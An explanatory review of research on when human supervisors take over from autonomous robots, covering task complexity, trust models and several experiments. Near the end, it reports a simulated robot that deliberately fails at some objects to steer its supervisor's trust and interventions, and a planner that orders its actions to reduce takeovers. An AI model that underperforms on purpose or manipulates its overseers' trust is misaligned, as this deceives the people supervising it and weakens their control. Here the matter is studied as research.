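# Task Complexity and Human Takeover of Autonomous Robots

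## What a robot supervisor decides

Many autonomous robots have a human supervisor, who can let the robot carry on or interrupt it and do the job by remote control. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people make this choice because an unattended robot may crash, while a person who keeps interrupting a competent robot wastes the labour it was meant to save. The choice depends largely on how hard the task is for the robot and for the person.

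*When To Seek Help* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) simulates a robot arm on a wheeled base that collects cans from grocery shelves and drops them into its own bin. In one situation, an obstacle lies in the direct path between the gripper and a can. The supervisor has a joystick and a screen with a wide view of the scene and close views from the arm. They can wait, or they can stop the arm before it tries and steer it to the can themselves. If the supervisor lets the arm try and it succeeds, the team scores 3 points. If the arm hits something or fails to get the can safely into the bin, the team loses 4. A takeover scores 0. Sometimes the arm asks the supervisor to collect the can instead of trying, and the team scores 1.

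A person who takes over unprompted scores 0 points, and one who takes over at the robot's request scores 1, though both drive the arm to the can manually. The experimenters set the score for an unprompted takeover at zero so that people would interrupt only when they expected the robot to fail. Such a takeover gives up 3 points if the arm would have succeeded and saves 4 if it would have crashed. People have much less to decide when the robot asks for help. The experimenters estimated that people who received a request took the joystick with probability 1.

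Outside a game, the consequences of each choice are harder to weigh. A collision can damage the robot or whatever it hits, and driving takes time. Watching the robot also takes attention that the supervisor may need for other work. In *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024) gave supervisors a second task, following a moving target, to see how it affected their decisions about taking over.

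### Supervisory control, teleoperation and shared autonomy

This arrangement is called supervisory control. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) traces the idea to a 1967 article by Ferrell and Sheridan about controlling a remote robot. The robot must be able to reach some goals independently, and the human sets the intermediate goals. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. The person at the grocery shelf does almost no planning or programming. They monitor the arm, judge whether it is heading for trouble, and sometimes intervene. They also learn from each success or crash what to expect from the next can.

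Teleoperation means controlling a robot directly from a distance, as the supervisor does with the joystick. *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots* (Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin, 2021) puts pure teleoperation at one end of a scale of "levels of autonomy" and full autonomy at the other, and studies robots that can move along the scale during a task. It calls a system human-initiative if only the operator can switch levels, and mixed-initiative if the robot's software can switch them too. The can-collecting arm falls between the two, because it can pass control to the person by asking but cannot take it back.

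Shared autonomy is a looser term that broadly covers any arrangement in which a person and a robot divide control of one task or pass it between them. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) uses it for frameworks that divide control authority between the operator and the autonomous system. *Enabling and Assessing Trust when Cooperating with Robots in Disaster Response (EASIER)* (2022) calls the existing definitions rough, with some centred on the technology and others on the interaction.

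Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, distinguish sharing control from trading it. In the passage that Abbink and colleagues quote, human and computer share control when they are active at the same time and trade control when they take turns. A person who uses a joystick to take over from a robot arm is trading control. Abbink and colleagues use "shared control" only for simultaneous action, which excludes trading, so the same setup counts as shared control under some papers' definitions but not others.

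They also say trading works well when the person has enough time to get back into the task and someone can reliably identify the situations that need a person. But a robot's competence depends on its surroundings, so its limits can shift quickly and without warning, and then nobody knows exactly when to trade. The shelf is an easier case because the supervisor can see the obstacle before the arm moves.

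### Trust and reliance

People use the word "trust" both for a state of mind and for the act of leaving a machine alone, but Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), call the first trust and the second reliance. They define trust as a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which for a robot supervisor means letting the robot carry on when they could take over.

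The separation comes from an older psychological framework, by Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow, which they often don't. Lee and See give the example of operators who trust an automatic system and mean to use it but have no time to switch it on, or who find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and self-confidence, a person's belief in their own ability at the controls, also matter. Trust therefore cannot be inferred directly from a takeover, since a supervisor may trust the arm and still take over because the next item on the shelf is a glass jar.

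The glass jar involves perceived risk, which combines how likely the supervisor thinks a failure is with how bad it would be. *Trust Us* uses perceived risk to connect Lee and See's definition of trust with its main rival, from Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), who define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions. In the combined model, a person weighs the attitude that Lee and See call trust against the perceived risk, and this determines their willingness to be vulnerable. Two supervisors with the same opinion of the arm can therefore behave differently because one of them has more to lose.

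People can rely on automation too much or too little. These errors are usually called misuse and disuse, terms that come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. For disuse, they cite paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers. At the grocery shelf, misuse would be leaving the arm to attempt cans it usually knocks over, and disuse would be taking the joystick for cans it almost always collects.

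A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a supervisor decided well. If a robot arm succeeds nine times in ten and crashes on the tenth, the supervisor who relied on it may still have made a good decision. Takeovers are even harder to judge, because nobody sees what the robot would have done. When automation carries out actions, the operator can assess its capability only while using it, according to *Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators’ Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006). A supervisor who always takes over at obstacles therefore never finds out whether the takeovers were needed.

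The 2011 Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident shows how hard it can be to judge whether operators are right to distrust a robot's autonomy. Chiou and colleagues report that the robots sent into the plant had various autonomous capabilities, but that people ran them purely by teleoperation because they did not trust those capabilities. The operators included plant workers with brief training, who drove for many hours in hazmat suits. Relying on teleoperation looks like disuse, but one cannot say the distrust was misplaced without knowing how the autonomous functions would have performed there. Chiou and colleagues also give unstructured, changing surroundings as a reason why autonomy is rare in disaster work, and a wrecked reactor building is an extreme case.

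### What makes a task complex

"Hard" is ambiguous in this field, and starting from the task itself removes some of the ambiguity. In *Task complexity*, Wood (1986) breaks any task into products, the acts required to make them, and the information cues that guide those acts. He distinguishes three kinds of complexity. Component complexity grows with the number of distinct acts and cues, coordinative complexity concerns how the acts must fit together in order and timing, and dynamic complexity is how much these demands change during the work. Donald Campbell, in a 1988 review, instead attributed complexity to having several possible paths to a goal, several outcomes to achieve at once, conflicts between those outcomes, or uncertainty about which path leads where.

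An obstacle in front of a can adds complexity on either account. The arm needs extra movements in the right order, and someone has to keep track of the clearance on each side. There are also several ways around the obstacle, any of which might fail. This complexity is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on who is doing the reaching.

A task's complexity is different from how hard it feels. Beckmann and Goode (2017), in *Missing the Wood for the Wrong Trees*, attribute complexity to the task and its situation, and difficulty to the person. Their work concerns simulated systems in which people adjust some variables to control others. Even when such a system is complex, familiar labels on its variables let people draw on what they already know. They group cues instead of handling each one separately, skip exploring how the system behaves, and do better than its complexity would suggest.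 Similarly, someone who has operated a similar robot arm for years might barely notice an obstacle that stops a beginner.

Difficulty also differs between the robot and the human, and remote control can make an easy human task hard. Most adults can stand upright while using both hands without thinking about it. According to *Teleoperation of Humanoid Robots* (2023), an operator making a humanoid robot do the same may have to manage the pose of both hands, the placement of the feet and the robot's balance all at once, and can fail very easily unless the robot handles a good part of this itself. Deciding whether a casualty in the rubble is alive is harder for the robot, and Chiou and colleagues list it among the judgements that still call for a human.

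A task's difficulty for the robot differs from its difficulty for the person at the joystick, and the supervisor has to estimate how hard it is for the robot. Expected failure is the supervisor's estimate of the probability that the robot will fail at the task. This estimate can be wrong. For example, a person who finds an obstacle awkward may assume that the robot arm will too, even though the arm's software handles it routinely.

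### Inferring trust from what people do

Experimenters can't directly observe a supervisor's trust in the robot or expectation that it will fail, and they can't keep stopping the work to ask. They can record the task, what the robot did, whether it succeeded, and whether the supervisor took over. A hidden-state model is a statistical model that infers an unobserved condition from such a record.

Mangalindan and colleagues used a model with two states, high trust and low trust. The model specifies how likely each state is at the start, how people tend to behave in each, and how likely a person is to switch states after a given event. An algorithm chose the probabilities that best fitted the records of 33 supervisors.

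At the start, the probability that this supervisor is in the high-trust state is 0.82. Faced with an obstructed can, a high-trust supervisor relies on the arm with probability 0.94 and a low-trust supervisor with probability 0.43. Before anything happens, then, the chance of reliance is

0.82 × 0.94 + 0.18 × 0.43 ≈ 0.85.

Suppose the supervisor does rely. People in either state might have done so, but people in the high state do it more often, so Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence) raises the probability of high trust:

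(0.82 × 0.94) ÷ 0.85 ≈ 0.91.

A takeover would have lowered it to about 0.32.

When the arm then hits the obstacle, the fitted model gives a 0.33 probability that a supervisor with high trust moves to low trust. If we ignore the small chance of a move from low trust to high, the probability of high trust falls to 0.91 × 0.67, or about 0.61. Repeating the first calculation with 0.61 in place of 0.82 gives a 0.74 chance of reliance at the next obstructed can. The predicted takeover rate therefore rises, without anyone questioning the supervisor, from 15% to 26% after one crash.

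Trust surely comes in degrees, so a model with only two states is crude, though the probability of being in the high-trust state can stand in for a degree. A more serious worry is that the algorithm only finds two states in which people behave differently. The researchers call these states high and low trust, but they could in principle reflect alertness or general caution. To check, Mangalindan and colleagues had supervisors rate their trust on an 11-point scale each time the robot cleared a shelf, and did not use these ratings to fit the model. The model's probability of high trust rose with the ratings, which supports the label. However, nobody chose any of the three lowest ratings, so the check provides little evidence about real distrust. The model's estimates are also less precise in the low-trust state, where the 0.43 above has a standard error of about 0.15.

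### Why a hard task pulls both ways

An obstacle in front of the can makes the arm more likely to fail, which is a reason for the supervisor to take over. But the supervisor would have to get around the same obstacle using a joystick and camera views. If that is harder for the supervisor than for the arm, the obstacle is also a reason to leave the arm alone.

Gao and Lee give this conflict a simple mathematical form. They treat the choice between automatic and manual control as a decision under risk, in which either of two faults may occur. One is a fault in the automation and the other compromises manual control. Their illustrative payoffs are these:

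| Choice | If the automation has a fault | If a fault compromises manual control |
|---|---|---|
| Rely on automation | −500 | +500 |
| Control manually | +200 | −200 |

The payoffs are arbitrary, except that Gao and Lee wanted relying on the automation to be the choice with more to gain and more to lose. Let *a* be the weight the operator gives to an automation fault and *m* the weight given to a fault in manual control. Taken at face value, the payoffs make relying worth −500*a* + 500*m* and manual control worth 200*a* − 200*m*, a difference of 700(*m* − *a*). The operator should therefore prefer the automation whenever *m* is greater than *a*. Their full model replaces the two weights with capabilities, and the preference depends on the difference between what the operator believes the automation can do and what they believe they can do by hand.

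The effect of complexity is hard to predict because it depends on the gap between the robot's success rate and the supervisor's. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the arm collects an unobstructed can 95 times in 100 and the supervisor manages 90. Relying on the arm is slightly better. With an obstacle, the arm drops to 70. If the supervisor drops to 50, the case for relying on the arm is stronger than before, even though the arm performs much worse. If the supervisor drops only to 85, they should take over. Someone who knows only how much harder the task became for the robot can't tell which of these cases applies.

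The scoring in the grocery-shelf game leaves out the supervisor's own skill. A takeover earns 0 points however well or badly the person drives, so a supervisor who plays for points has no reason to worry about their driving. People's choices in the game are evidence of how they respond when the robot becomes less reliable, but much weaker evidence of what they would do if they could also lose points by crashing the arm themselves.

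## Reliance on easy and hard tasks

People supervising the can-collecting arm almost never interrupted it when the path to the can was clear, but they took over in nearly one attempt in five when an obstacle was in the way. Mangalindan and colleagues ran this shelf-picking experiment to fit their hidden-state model of trust. However, the arm also failed much more often on the obstructed cans, so the experiment alone can't show whether people were responding to the task's difficulty or to the robot's track record.

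### The shelf-picking experiment

The experimenters recruited 39 first- and second-year college students, most of them from outside engineering, and paid each $15 for about an hour. The students watched a video of the robot at work and were told that it could usually recognise how complex the surroundings were, would adjust itself to collect the cans safely, and might occasionally ask for help. They then practised with easy and hard cans and interrupted the arm a few times to learn the joystick.

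Each student supervised 71 trials, one per can. In 41 trials the can was easy, with a clear path between it and the gripper, and in the other 30 it was hard, with an obstacle blocking the path. The arm asked for help with probability 0.10 on easy cans and 0.33 on hard ones. When it tried to pick up a can, it succeeded with probability 0.97 on easy cans and 0.75 on hard ones. The experimenters chose these success rates in advance because they thought people would expect the arm to do better on easy cans. Each outcome was drawn at random at the chosen rate, so the arm was more likely to fail on hard cans, but not because the obstacle got in its way.

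The experimenters excluded the data of six people who had kept checking their phones, stopped paying attention or failed to follow basic instructions, leaving 33 participants. This makes sense in a study of how people decide, but it means the results describe only supervisors who were watching the robot.

| Type of can | Robot success rate | Reliance at high trust | Reliance at low trust | Takeover rate, all supervisors |
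|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (clear path) | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.6% |
| Hard (obstacle) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.43 | 18.5% |

The last column is based on a count of the times people took over from the robot, roughly 7 in 1,200 attempts on easy cans and 120 in 660 on hard ones. The two reliance columns are estimates from the model. The counts are consistent with the estimates. If supervisors were in the high-trust state for about three quarters of the attempts on each kind of can, the model gives a takeover rate of 18.5% on hard cans and 0.7% on easy ones.

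According to the model, trust makes almost no difference on easy cans, where even a supervisor with low trust leaves the arm alone 97% of the time. On hard cans, the same supervisor leaves it alone only 43% of the time. The 43% estimate is imprecise, but even two standard errors higher, at 73%, reliance is still well below 97%.

### Difficulty or failure?

The arm failed on 25% of its attempts at hard cans and 3% of its attempts at easy ones. If the experimenters had marked the unreliable cans with a red label instead of an obstacle, an observant supervisor would soon have noticed that the arm tended to crash at red labels and started taking over there, although a label makes nothing harder to reach. Another supervisor might take over at the first obstacle, before any crash, because the gap looks too narrow. We can't determine from the takeover rates whether supervisors took over because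 of earlier crashes or because the reach looked difficult.

The help requests are a further complication because the arm asked for help about three times as often on hard cans, and people may have concluded that it was less confident there. Looking only at the first few obstacles, before the supervisor had seen the arm crash, would help, but the published rates pool all the trials.

A later experiment by the same group removes the difference in success rates. In *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025) asked people to play a hospital worker who counts medicines and gets them to patients' rooms. In each trial, a robot offers to make the delivery, and a screen shows whether it involves one room (easy) or several (hard). The worker either sends the robot out alone or drives it by remote control, then does a counting task with coloured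 shapes. A robot sent out alone completes 75% of both easy and hard deliveries. If it fails, it offers an explanation, an apology or a denial, and the experiment was mainly designed to compare how these messages affect trust.

The experimenters recruited 19 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific and excluded three who didn't seem to take the task seriously. The remaining 16 each made 60 decisions after five practice trials. The experimenters fitted a similar two-state model to these decisions. In the high-trust state, people sent the robot out alone with probability 1.00 on easy deliveries and 0.91 on hard ones. In the low-trust state, the probabilities were 0.51 and 0.46.

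People relied on the robot a little less for hard deliveries, even though it was just as good at them. Mangalindan and colleagues attribute this to perceived risk, which they think rises with complexity. People understandably expect more failures on hard deliveries, since a robot that must visit several rooms seems to have more chances to go wrong. This expectation is hard to unlearn because, after 15 autonomous deliveries of each kind, luck alone would typically make the two observed success rates differ by about 13 percentage points.

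The drop from 0.51 to 0.46 may be noise. The paper gives no standard errors for these estimates, but by a rough calculation, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.03 even if all 960 decisions had come from people in the low-trust state, with half of them about hard deliveries. The true figure must be larger, because some of the decisions came from people in the high-trust state. The drop from 1.00 to 0.91 is easier to believe, because high-trust supervisors almost never drove an easy delivery themselves, according to the model.

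### Comparing the two experiments

The reliance estimates for hard tasks are very similar in the two experiments (0.94 and 0.43 for the arm, 0.91 and 0.46 for the delivery robot). Both robots succeeded on 75% of these tasks. On easy tasks, people with low trust left the arm alone 97% of the time when it succeeded on 97% of its attempts, but sent the delivery robot out only 51% of the time when it succeeded on 75%. One would expect this if people with low trust cared mostly about how often the robot fails and little about how hard the task looks.

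The high-trust estimates don't follow this pattern. Reliance fell by 6 points between easy and hard cans and by 9 points between easy and hard deliveries, so the gap was no smaller when success rates were equal. Difficulty has a small effect on trusting supervisors in both experiments, and the effect doesn't seem to depend on the robot doing worse.

One shouldn't read too much into the close match on hard tasks, because the experiments differed in many other ways. One group was young students in a laboratory, and the other was online workers with a median age of 35. The person at the shelf relied on the arm by doing nothing and could look at the obstacle before deciding. The hospital worker had to choose between two options before the robot moved, knowing only the number of rooms. Driving a delivery earned points, while an unprompted takeover of the arm earned none.

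The labels "high trust" and "low trust" may not mean the same thing in both studies, because the researchers fitted a separate model to each. At the start, the probability of low trust was 0.18 in the shelf-picking experiment and 0.94 in the medicine-delivery experiment. Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that the delivery group began with low trust because they were older and had seen failures in practice. Whatever the reason, the difference is so large that "low trust" is unlikely to describe exactly the same attitude in both experiments.

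The medicine-delivery experiment may also understate the effect of difficulty. Driving to several rooms takes longer than driving to one, but a manual delivery earned the same number of points in both cases, so people had an extra reason to send the robot on hard deliveries. If that reason had much influence, the worry about failure must have been strong enough to outweigh it.

Together, the two experiments make it likely that the robot's higher failure rate accounts for much of the large gap in reliance among low-trust supervisors at the shelf, but they don't show exactly how much. Measuring this would require an experiment that keeps the task, supervisors and decision point the same while varying the obstacle and the failure rate independently.

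### Search and rescue: more reliance on hard tasks

The closest thing to such an experiment is the third study in a doctoral thesis, *Human factors of semi-autonomous robots for urban search and rescue* (Gabrecht, 2016). In it, 39 people searched a simulated office building after an explosion, using a robot that could drive itself and mark targets. They could switch between autonomous and manual control at any time, though the experimenter encouraged them to use the autonomous mode. They also had a counting task on a second screen.

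Every participant searched at three levels of difficulty. In the easiest, each room held 20 to 30 objects and participants looked only for casualties. In the hardest, each room held 60 to 70 objects, and participants also had to find hazard signs and evidence of a terrorist attack, such as bombs. Separately, Gabrecht divided the participants into three groups. The robot made no mistakes in one group, missed a target in another, and missed a target and wrongly marked another in the third.

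The robot's reliability affected how long people drove manually. They drove manually 12% of the time with the perfect robot, 19% with the robot that made one mistake and 25% with the one that made two. Task difficulty had no significant effect. These results suggest that people took over because of the robot's failures rather than the difficulty of the task, but the study has two weaknesses.

People had to switch to manual control to correct the robot's mistakes, for example to delete a wrong marker. Some of the extra manual driving with the less reliable robots was therefore spent correcting errors that had already happened, rather than taking over because people expected an error.

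Second, people overlooked more of the robot's misses when the rooms were full of debris. Gabrecht calculated the robot's apparent performance by leaving out the mistakes the person never noticed. By this measure, the robot appeared to find 77% of its targets in the easiest searches and 86% in the hardest, although its programmed mistakes were the same. If people rely more on a robot that seems to be doing well, this could have cancelled out any tendency to take over because the task was hard. This could hardly happen at the grocery shelf, where a collision is easy to see.

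The result of Gabrecht's fourth study conflicts more directly with the shelf-picking experiment. Thirty people each did two searches with six targets, half in easy surroundings and half in hard ones. The robot's programmed performance was the same throughout. The table shows what happened to the targets.

| What happened to the target | Easy search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Robot found it | 31% | 42% |
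| Robot missed it, person found it | 28% | 26% |
| Person found it while driving manually | 31% | 13% |
| Person missed it while driving manually | 4% | 3% |
| Both robot and person missed it | 5% | 17% |

People left more of the hard search to the robot. They were in manual control at 35% of the targets in the easy search and 16% in the hard one. These percentages combine the hits and misses in the table, so failing to see more targets while driving manually wouldn't explain the difference. Gabrecht suggests that people relied on the robot too little in the easy search and too much in the hard one, where they let more of its mistakes through.

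People spent an average of 37% of their time in manual mode, with no significant difference between the two searches, which makes this interpretation less certain. Perhaps people in an uncluttered room could spot a casualty from a distance and drive over to mark it before the robot got there on its own, and so found more targets manually without driving manually for longer. The statistical test also treats each target as an independent observation, although every person contributed twelve, so it overstates the evidence for a difference in how targets were found.

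Still, it makes sense that difficulty would have the opposite effect here. Clutter made the search harder for the person, but the simulated robot kept the same programmed success rate. The robot's performance therefore improved relative to the person's, which is a good reason to rely on it more. In the shelf-picking experiment, by contrast, the hard tasks were hard for the robot.

Gabrecht describes an older experiment by Munjal Desai that also varied difficulty directly. People used a real robot to get past boxes in a corridor, and Desai made the task easier by leaving more room between the boxes. With more room, people did better and rated their own performance more highly, but their trust ratings did not change. This agrees with the idea that difficulty has little effect on people's opinion of a robot unless it changes how well the robot seems to work.

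### A caregiver's robot, and a dial for assistance

People did take over more on the harder task in *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues, 2021). Twenty people used a robot with a camera and screen to look in on an older person's home. In the easy task, they drove up to the resident (played by a humanoid robot), exchanged greetings and returned to the charging station. In the hard task, they inspected the home, which included checking that the door was closed, looking for things on the floor that could cause a fall, and seeing whether the kitchen tap was running.

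People could take over driving while the robot was navigating by itself. Twelve did so, three in the easy task and nine in the hard one. With so few people, this is weak evidence that takeovers are more likely in the hard task. If each of the twelve had been equally likely to take over in either task, a split at least this uneven would occur about 15% of the time.

The study also has the same confound as the shelf-picking experiment, since Olatunji and colleagues report that the automation failed more often in the hard task. The hard task was also longer, which gave people more opportunities to switch, and it involved a lot of looking around, which was easier under manual control. The experimenters had allowed switching partly because the autonomous mode could bring the robot to the kitchen but was less precise at pointing the camera at the tap. Someone who takes over to aim the camera may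 have complete confidence in the robot's navigation.

Human takeover can be partial. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025) gave 24 people a joystick for steering a robot arm and a dial that set how much of each movement's direction came from the robot rather than the person, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The easy task was to grasp a tall, thin bottle by its side, and the hard task was to take a golf ball off a tee, which needs more precise alignment.

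This design could show whether people want more help from a robot when a task gets harder for both of them, but Collier and colleagues report the dial settings for both tasks together. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near 0.5, where the dial started, and in two thirds of the trials people never moved the dial after the trial began. Many people may have accepted the default. Collier and colleagues also mention a 2013 study by Dragan and Srinivasa, in which how much assistance people preferred seemed to depend on how complex they thought the task was and how accurately the robot predicted what they wanted.

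In these studies, takeover rose sharply on hard tasks only where the robot also failed more often on them. Where the robot succeeded equally often on easy and hard tasks, people relied on it slightly less on the hard ones in the hospital, about as much in Gabrecht's third study, and more in the fourth. Supervisors seem to respond mainly to how likely they think the robot is to fail, so they take over more on hard tasks when they expect it to fail more often on them.

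### Does low trust cause takeovers?

Mangalindan and colleagues conclude from the shelf-picking experiment that people are more likely to intervene when their trust is low, particularly on hard tasks. However, their algorithm had no measurement of trust. If a supervisor takes over at five obstructed cans in a row, the algorithm will put them in the low-trust state because of those takeovers, so low trust can't serve as independent evidence of why they took over.

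The survey answers matter to the argument because they measure trust independently of the takeovers. In the shelf-picking experiment, the model's probability of high trust rose with people's ratings on a 0-to-10 scale, but mostly at the lower end. On the fitted curve, it goes from 0.46 at a rating of 3 to 0.81 at 5, and then only to 0.88 at 10. The model therefore gives nearly the same probability for a supervisor who is neutral about the robot as for one who trusts it completely. Since nobody gave a rating below 3, this check on the model depends heavily on ratings between 3 and 5, where the curve is steep.

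People who reported more trust in the robot also reported relying on it more. On the fitted line, each extra point of trust corresponds to 0.63 points more reliance. This result doesn't depend on the model. However, people answered both questions at the same time and on the same kind of scale, so someone who tends to give high ratings would have done so on both. Reliance was also self-reported, rather than measured by counting takeovers.

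The medicine-delivery experiment provides a better check of the model's trust estimates. People rated their trust from 1 to 10 after every delivery. Mangalindan and colleagues averaged the ratings and the model's estimates over groups of three trials, excluding one person who gave the same rating every time. In the fitted curve, the probability of high trust rises from 0.08 at a rating of 2 to 0.50 at 5 and 0.89 at 8. This is good evidence that the model's hidden state is related to what people mean by trust.

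The researchers overstate the match when they call the model's estimates "isomorphic" to the ratings in both experiments. They fitted the curves to medians, which can rise smoothly even if supervisors with the same rating get very different estimates. In the shelf-picking data, the estimates did vary a lot at the middle ratings, so a supervisor's rating would be a poor guide to the model's estimate for that person.

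Even a perfect match between trust ratings and the model's estimates would not show that low trust causes takeovers. After a robot fails, people tend to lower their trust ratings, and the model's estimate falls too. People may also become more likely to take over because they expect another failure. The ratings and estimates could therefore rise and fall together because both follow the robot's record, even if trust itself had no influence on people's decisions to take over.

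An experiment could test for an effect of trust by changing trust without changing the task, for instance by telling only some supervisors that the robot has a poor record elsewhere. The warning might still work by raising their expected failure, so the experimenters would need to ask about expected failure and trust separately. Another test would compare supervisors who have seen the same recent successes and failures but report different levels of trust, to see whether the less trusting ones take over more often on the next hard task. The medicine-delivery data seem suitable for this because they include a trust rating after every trial, but the published analysis compares the ratings only with the model's estimates, not with people's next decisions.

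## Perceived risk and the cost of failure

Perceived risk includes both the likelihood of a failure and its severity. A supervisor who expects a robot to fail one time in four may sensibly leave it alone if a failure would do little harm, but take over if it would injure someone. The experiments on easy and hard tasks mostly concerned likelihood. The penalty for a crash was 4 points at both easy and hard cans, and the penalty for a failed delivery was the same whether the robot had one room to visit or several.

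The likelihood of a failure and its severity can change independently. Suppose a hospital robot carrying clean towels gets lost on one trip in ten. If it carried blood for an operation instead, getting lost would be far more serious but no more likely. Sending it with the towels through a crowded corridor instead of an empty one would only raise the chance of failure. A supervisor might take over in both cases, so researchers can't tell from the takeover alone what the supervisor was worried about.

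The simplest way to combine the probability of failure with the size of the loss is to multiply them. By this measure, a 1-in-10 chance of losing 40 points is as bad as a 4-in-10 chance of losing 10.

### The table-clearing experiment

Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, varied the cost of failure within one short task. A robot arm clears three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table, one object at a time. When the arm starts moving towards an object, the person either lets it continue or picks up the object themselves. The participants knew the scores in advance:

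| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Can of fish | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

A dropped bottle costs nothing because the person can pick it up again. A dropped can spills its contents, and a dropped glass breaks.

To find out how people behave in this task, Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and kept the data of 222. Participants watched videos of the arm and answered four questions before the first object and after each one, such as how far they could count on the robot to do its job. The experimenters averaged the answers into a trust score from 1 to 7. The robot always succeeded in one data collection session and failed often in another.

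People took over most often for the glass, less often for the can and least often for the bottles. They let the robot try the bottles even when they had little trust in it, but tended to step in for the glass unless their trust was high. In this task, low trust made a difference mainly where a failure would have worse consequences, whereas in the shelf task it did so mainly for hard cans, where the arm was more likely to fail.

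The trust model has two steps. It first turns the person's trust, θ, into a belief *b* that the robot will succeed with the object in front of it:

*b* = S(γθ + η), where S(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−*x*).

The function S squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and each kind of object has its own fitted values of γ and η. The second step gives the probability that the person relies on the robot:

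S(*b* × score for success + (1 − *b*) × score for failure).

If a person believes the robot has a 50% chance of success with every object, relying on it is worth an average of 0.5 points for a bottle, −1 for the can and −3 for the glass. The formula then gives takeover probabilities of 38%, 73% and 95%. These differences come entirely from the scores, since the expected chance of failure is the same for each object. If the person's belief in success rises to 90%, the probabilities fall to 29%, 20% and 14%. The order reverses because relying on the robot is now worth the most for the glass.

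These numbers illustrate the mechanism but would make poor forecasts. Even if a person is certain that the robot will succeed, the formula gives a 27% chance that they take over at a bottle, because letting the robot succeed gains only 1 point. That does not fit well with the behavior of people who let the robot try the bottles regardless of how much they trusted it.

Chen and colleagues also fitted a simpler model in which beliefs about the robot never change. The model with trust fitted slightly better, with a log-likelihood (higher is better) of −153.4 against −156.4. But it has at least three more adjustable parameters, and the two models would be about level under the Akaike criterion, which penalizes extra parameters. Both give the same ordering of glass, can and bottle, so the evidence that the object matters doesn't depend on the evidence for trust.

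A bigger problem is that the object may change how likely people think the robot is to fail, as well as how bad a failure would be. A wine glass looks harder to grip than a plastic bottle, and people may have stopped the robot partly because they thought it more likely to drop the glass. The trust questionnaire covered the robot as a whole, so it can't show whether this happened. Bets are one way to measure expected failure separately. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people saw a photograph of a workspace and bet on whether a robot would get a plastic bottle into the trash, then watched a video of the attempt. Each losing bet on the robot took $2 off their payout. If people placed the same bets on a robot handling a glass, any extra reluctance to bet on it would reflect expected failure, because they would lose the same $2 whether it dropped a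 glass or a bottle.

Chen and colleagues used their model to plan the order in which the robot should clear the table. The planning software estimates trust from the person's actions and looks for the order with the highest expected team score. It puts the three bottles first, then the can, and the glass last. People rarely stop the robot at a bottle, and each success makes them less likely to stop it later. A second robot, whose software ignored changes in trust, cleared the most valuable objects first, starting with the glass.

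Two experiments compared the robots, one online with 201 people watching videos and one in a laboratory with 20 people and a real arm. Both robots always succeeded, so every takeover at the can or the glass lost points. Online, the robot that began with the bottles had 54% fewer takeovers at the can and 31% fewer at the glass than the other robot. In the laboratory, nobody stopped it at the can, and it had 71% fewer takeovers at the glass. The scores for breaking the glass were the same in both groups, but people had watched the bottles-first robot handle four other objects before it reached for the glass, so they presumably thought it was less likely to fail.

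If the robot is bad at handling glasses, the best order changes. Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that fails at the glass nine times in ten. With 3 points gained for a success and 9 lost for a failure, letting it try yields an average of 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 points, so the team does much better if the person takes over. This robot goes for the glass first, while trust is still low. In another simulation, the robot could also fail on purpose. It reached for the can to test whether the person would stop it. If they didn't, it deliberately failed at the bottles so that they would step in at the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan lost an average of 1.36 points, compared with 1.65 for a plan designed to maximise trust.

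### The break-even success probability

How reliable does a robot have to be before a supervisor should leave it alone? Let *G* be the payoff if the robot succeeds, *L* the payoff if it fails (usually negative) and *V* the payoff for taking over. If the robot succeeds with probability *p*, relying on it is worth

*pG* + (1 − *p*)*L*

on average. Relying is at least as good as taking over when this is no less than *V*. Rearranging gives

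*p* ≥ (*V* − *L*) ÷ (*G* − *L*).

The right-hand side is the break-even success probability. The top of the fraction is how much better a takeover is than a failure, and the bottom is how much better a success is than a failure. In the table-clearing task, the break-even probability is 0 for a bottle, 4/6 (about 0.67) for the can, and 9/12 (0.75) for the glass. Someone who thinks the robot has a 70% chance of success with every object should therefore take over only for the glass.

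*Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller criterion for choosing whether a person or a machine should detect failures. It uses the probabilities that each will miss a failure or raise a false alarm, the prior probability of a failure, and the costs and benefits of right and wrong decisions. The break-even formula is simpler because it treats the payoff for taking over as certain. That assumption fits the scoring in both the shelf-picking and medicine-delivery experiments, where a takeover earned the same points however well the person drove.

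| | Shelf-picking, hard can | Medicine delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds (*G*) | +3 | +50 |
| Robot fails (*L*) | −4 | −100 |
| Person takes over (*V*) | 0 | +30 |
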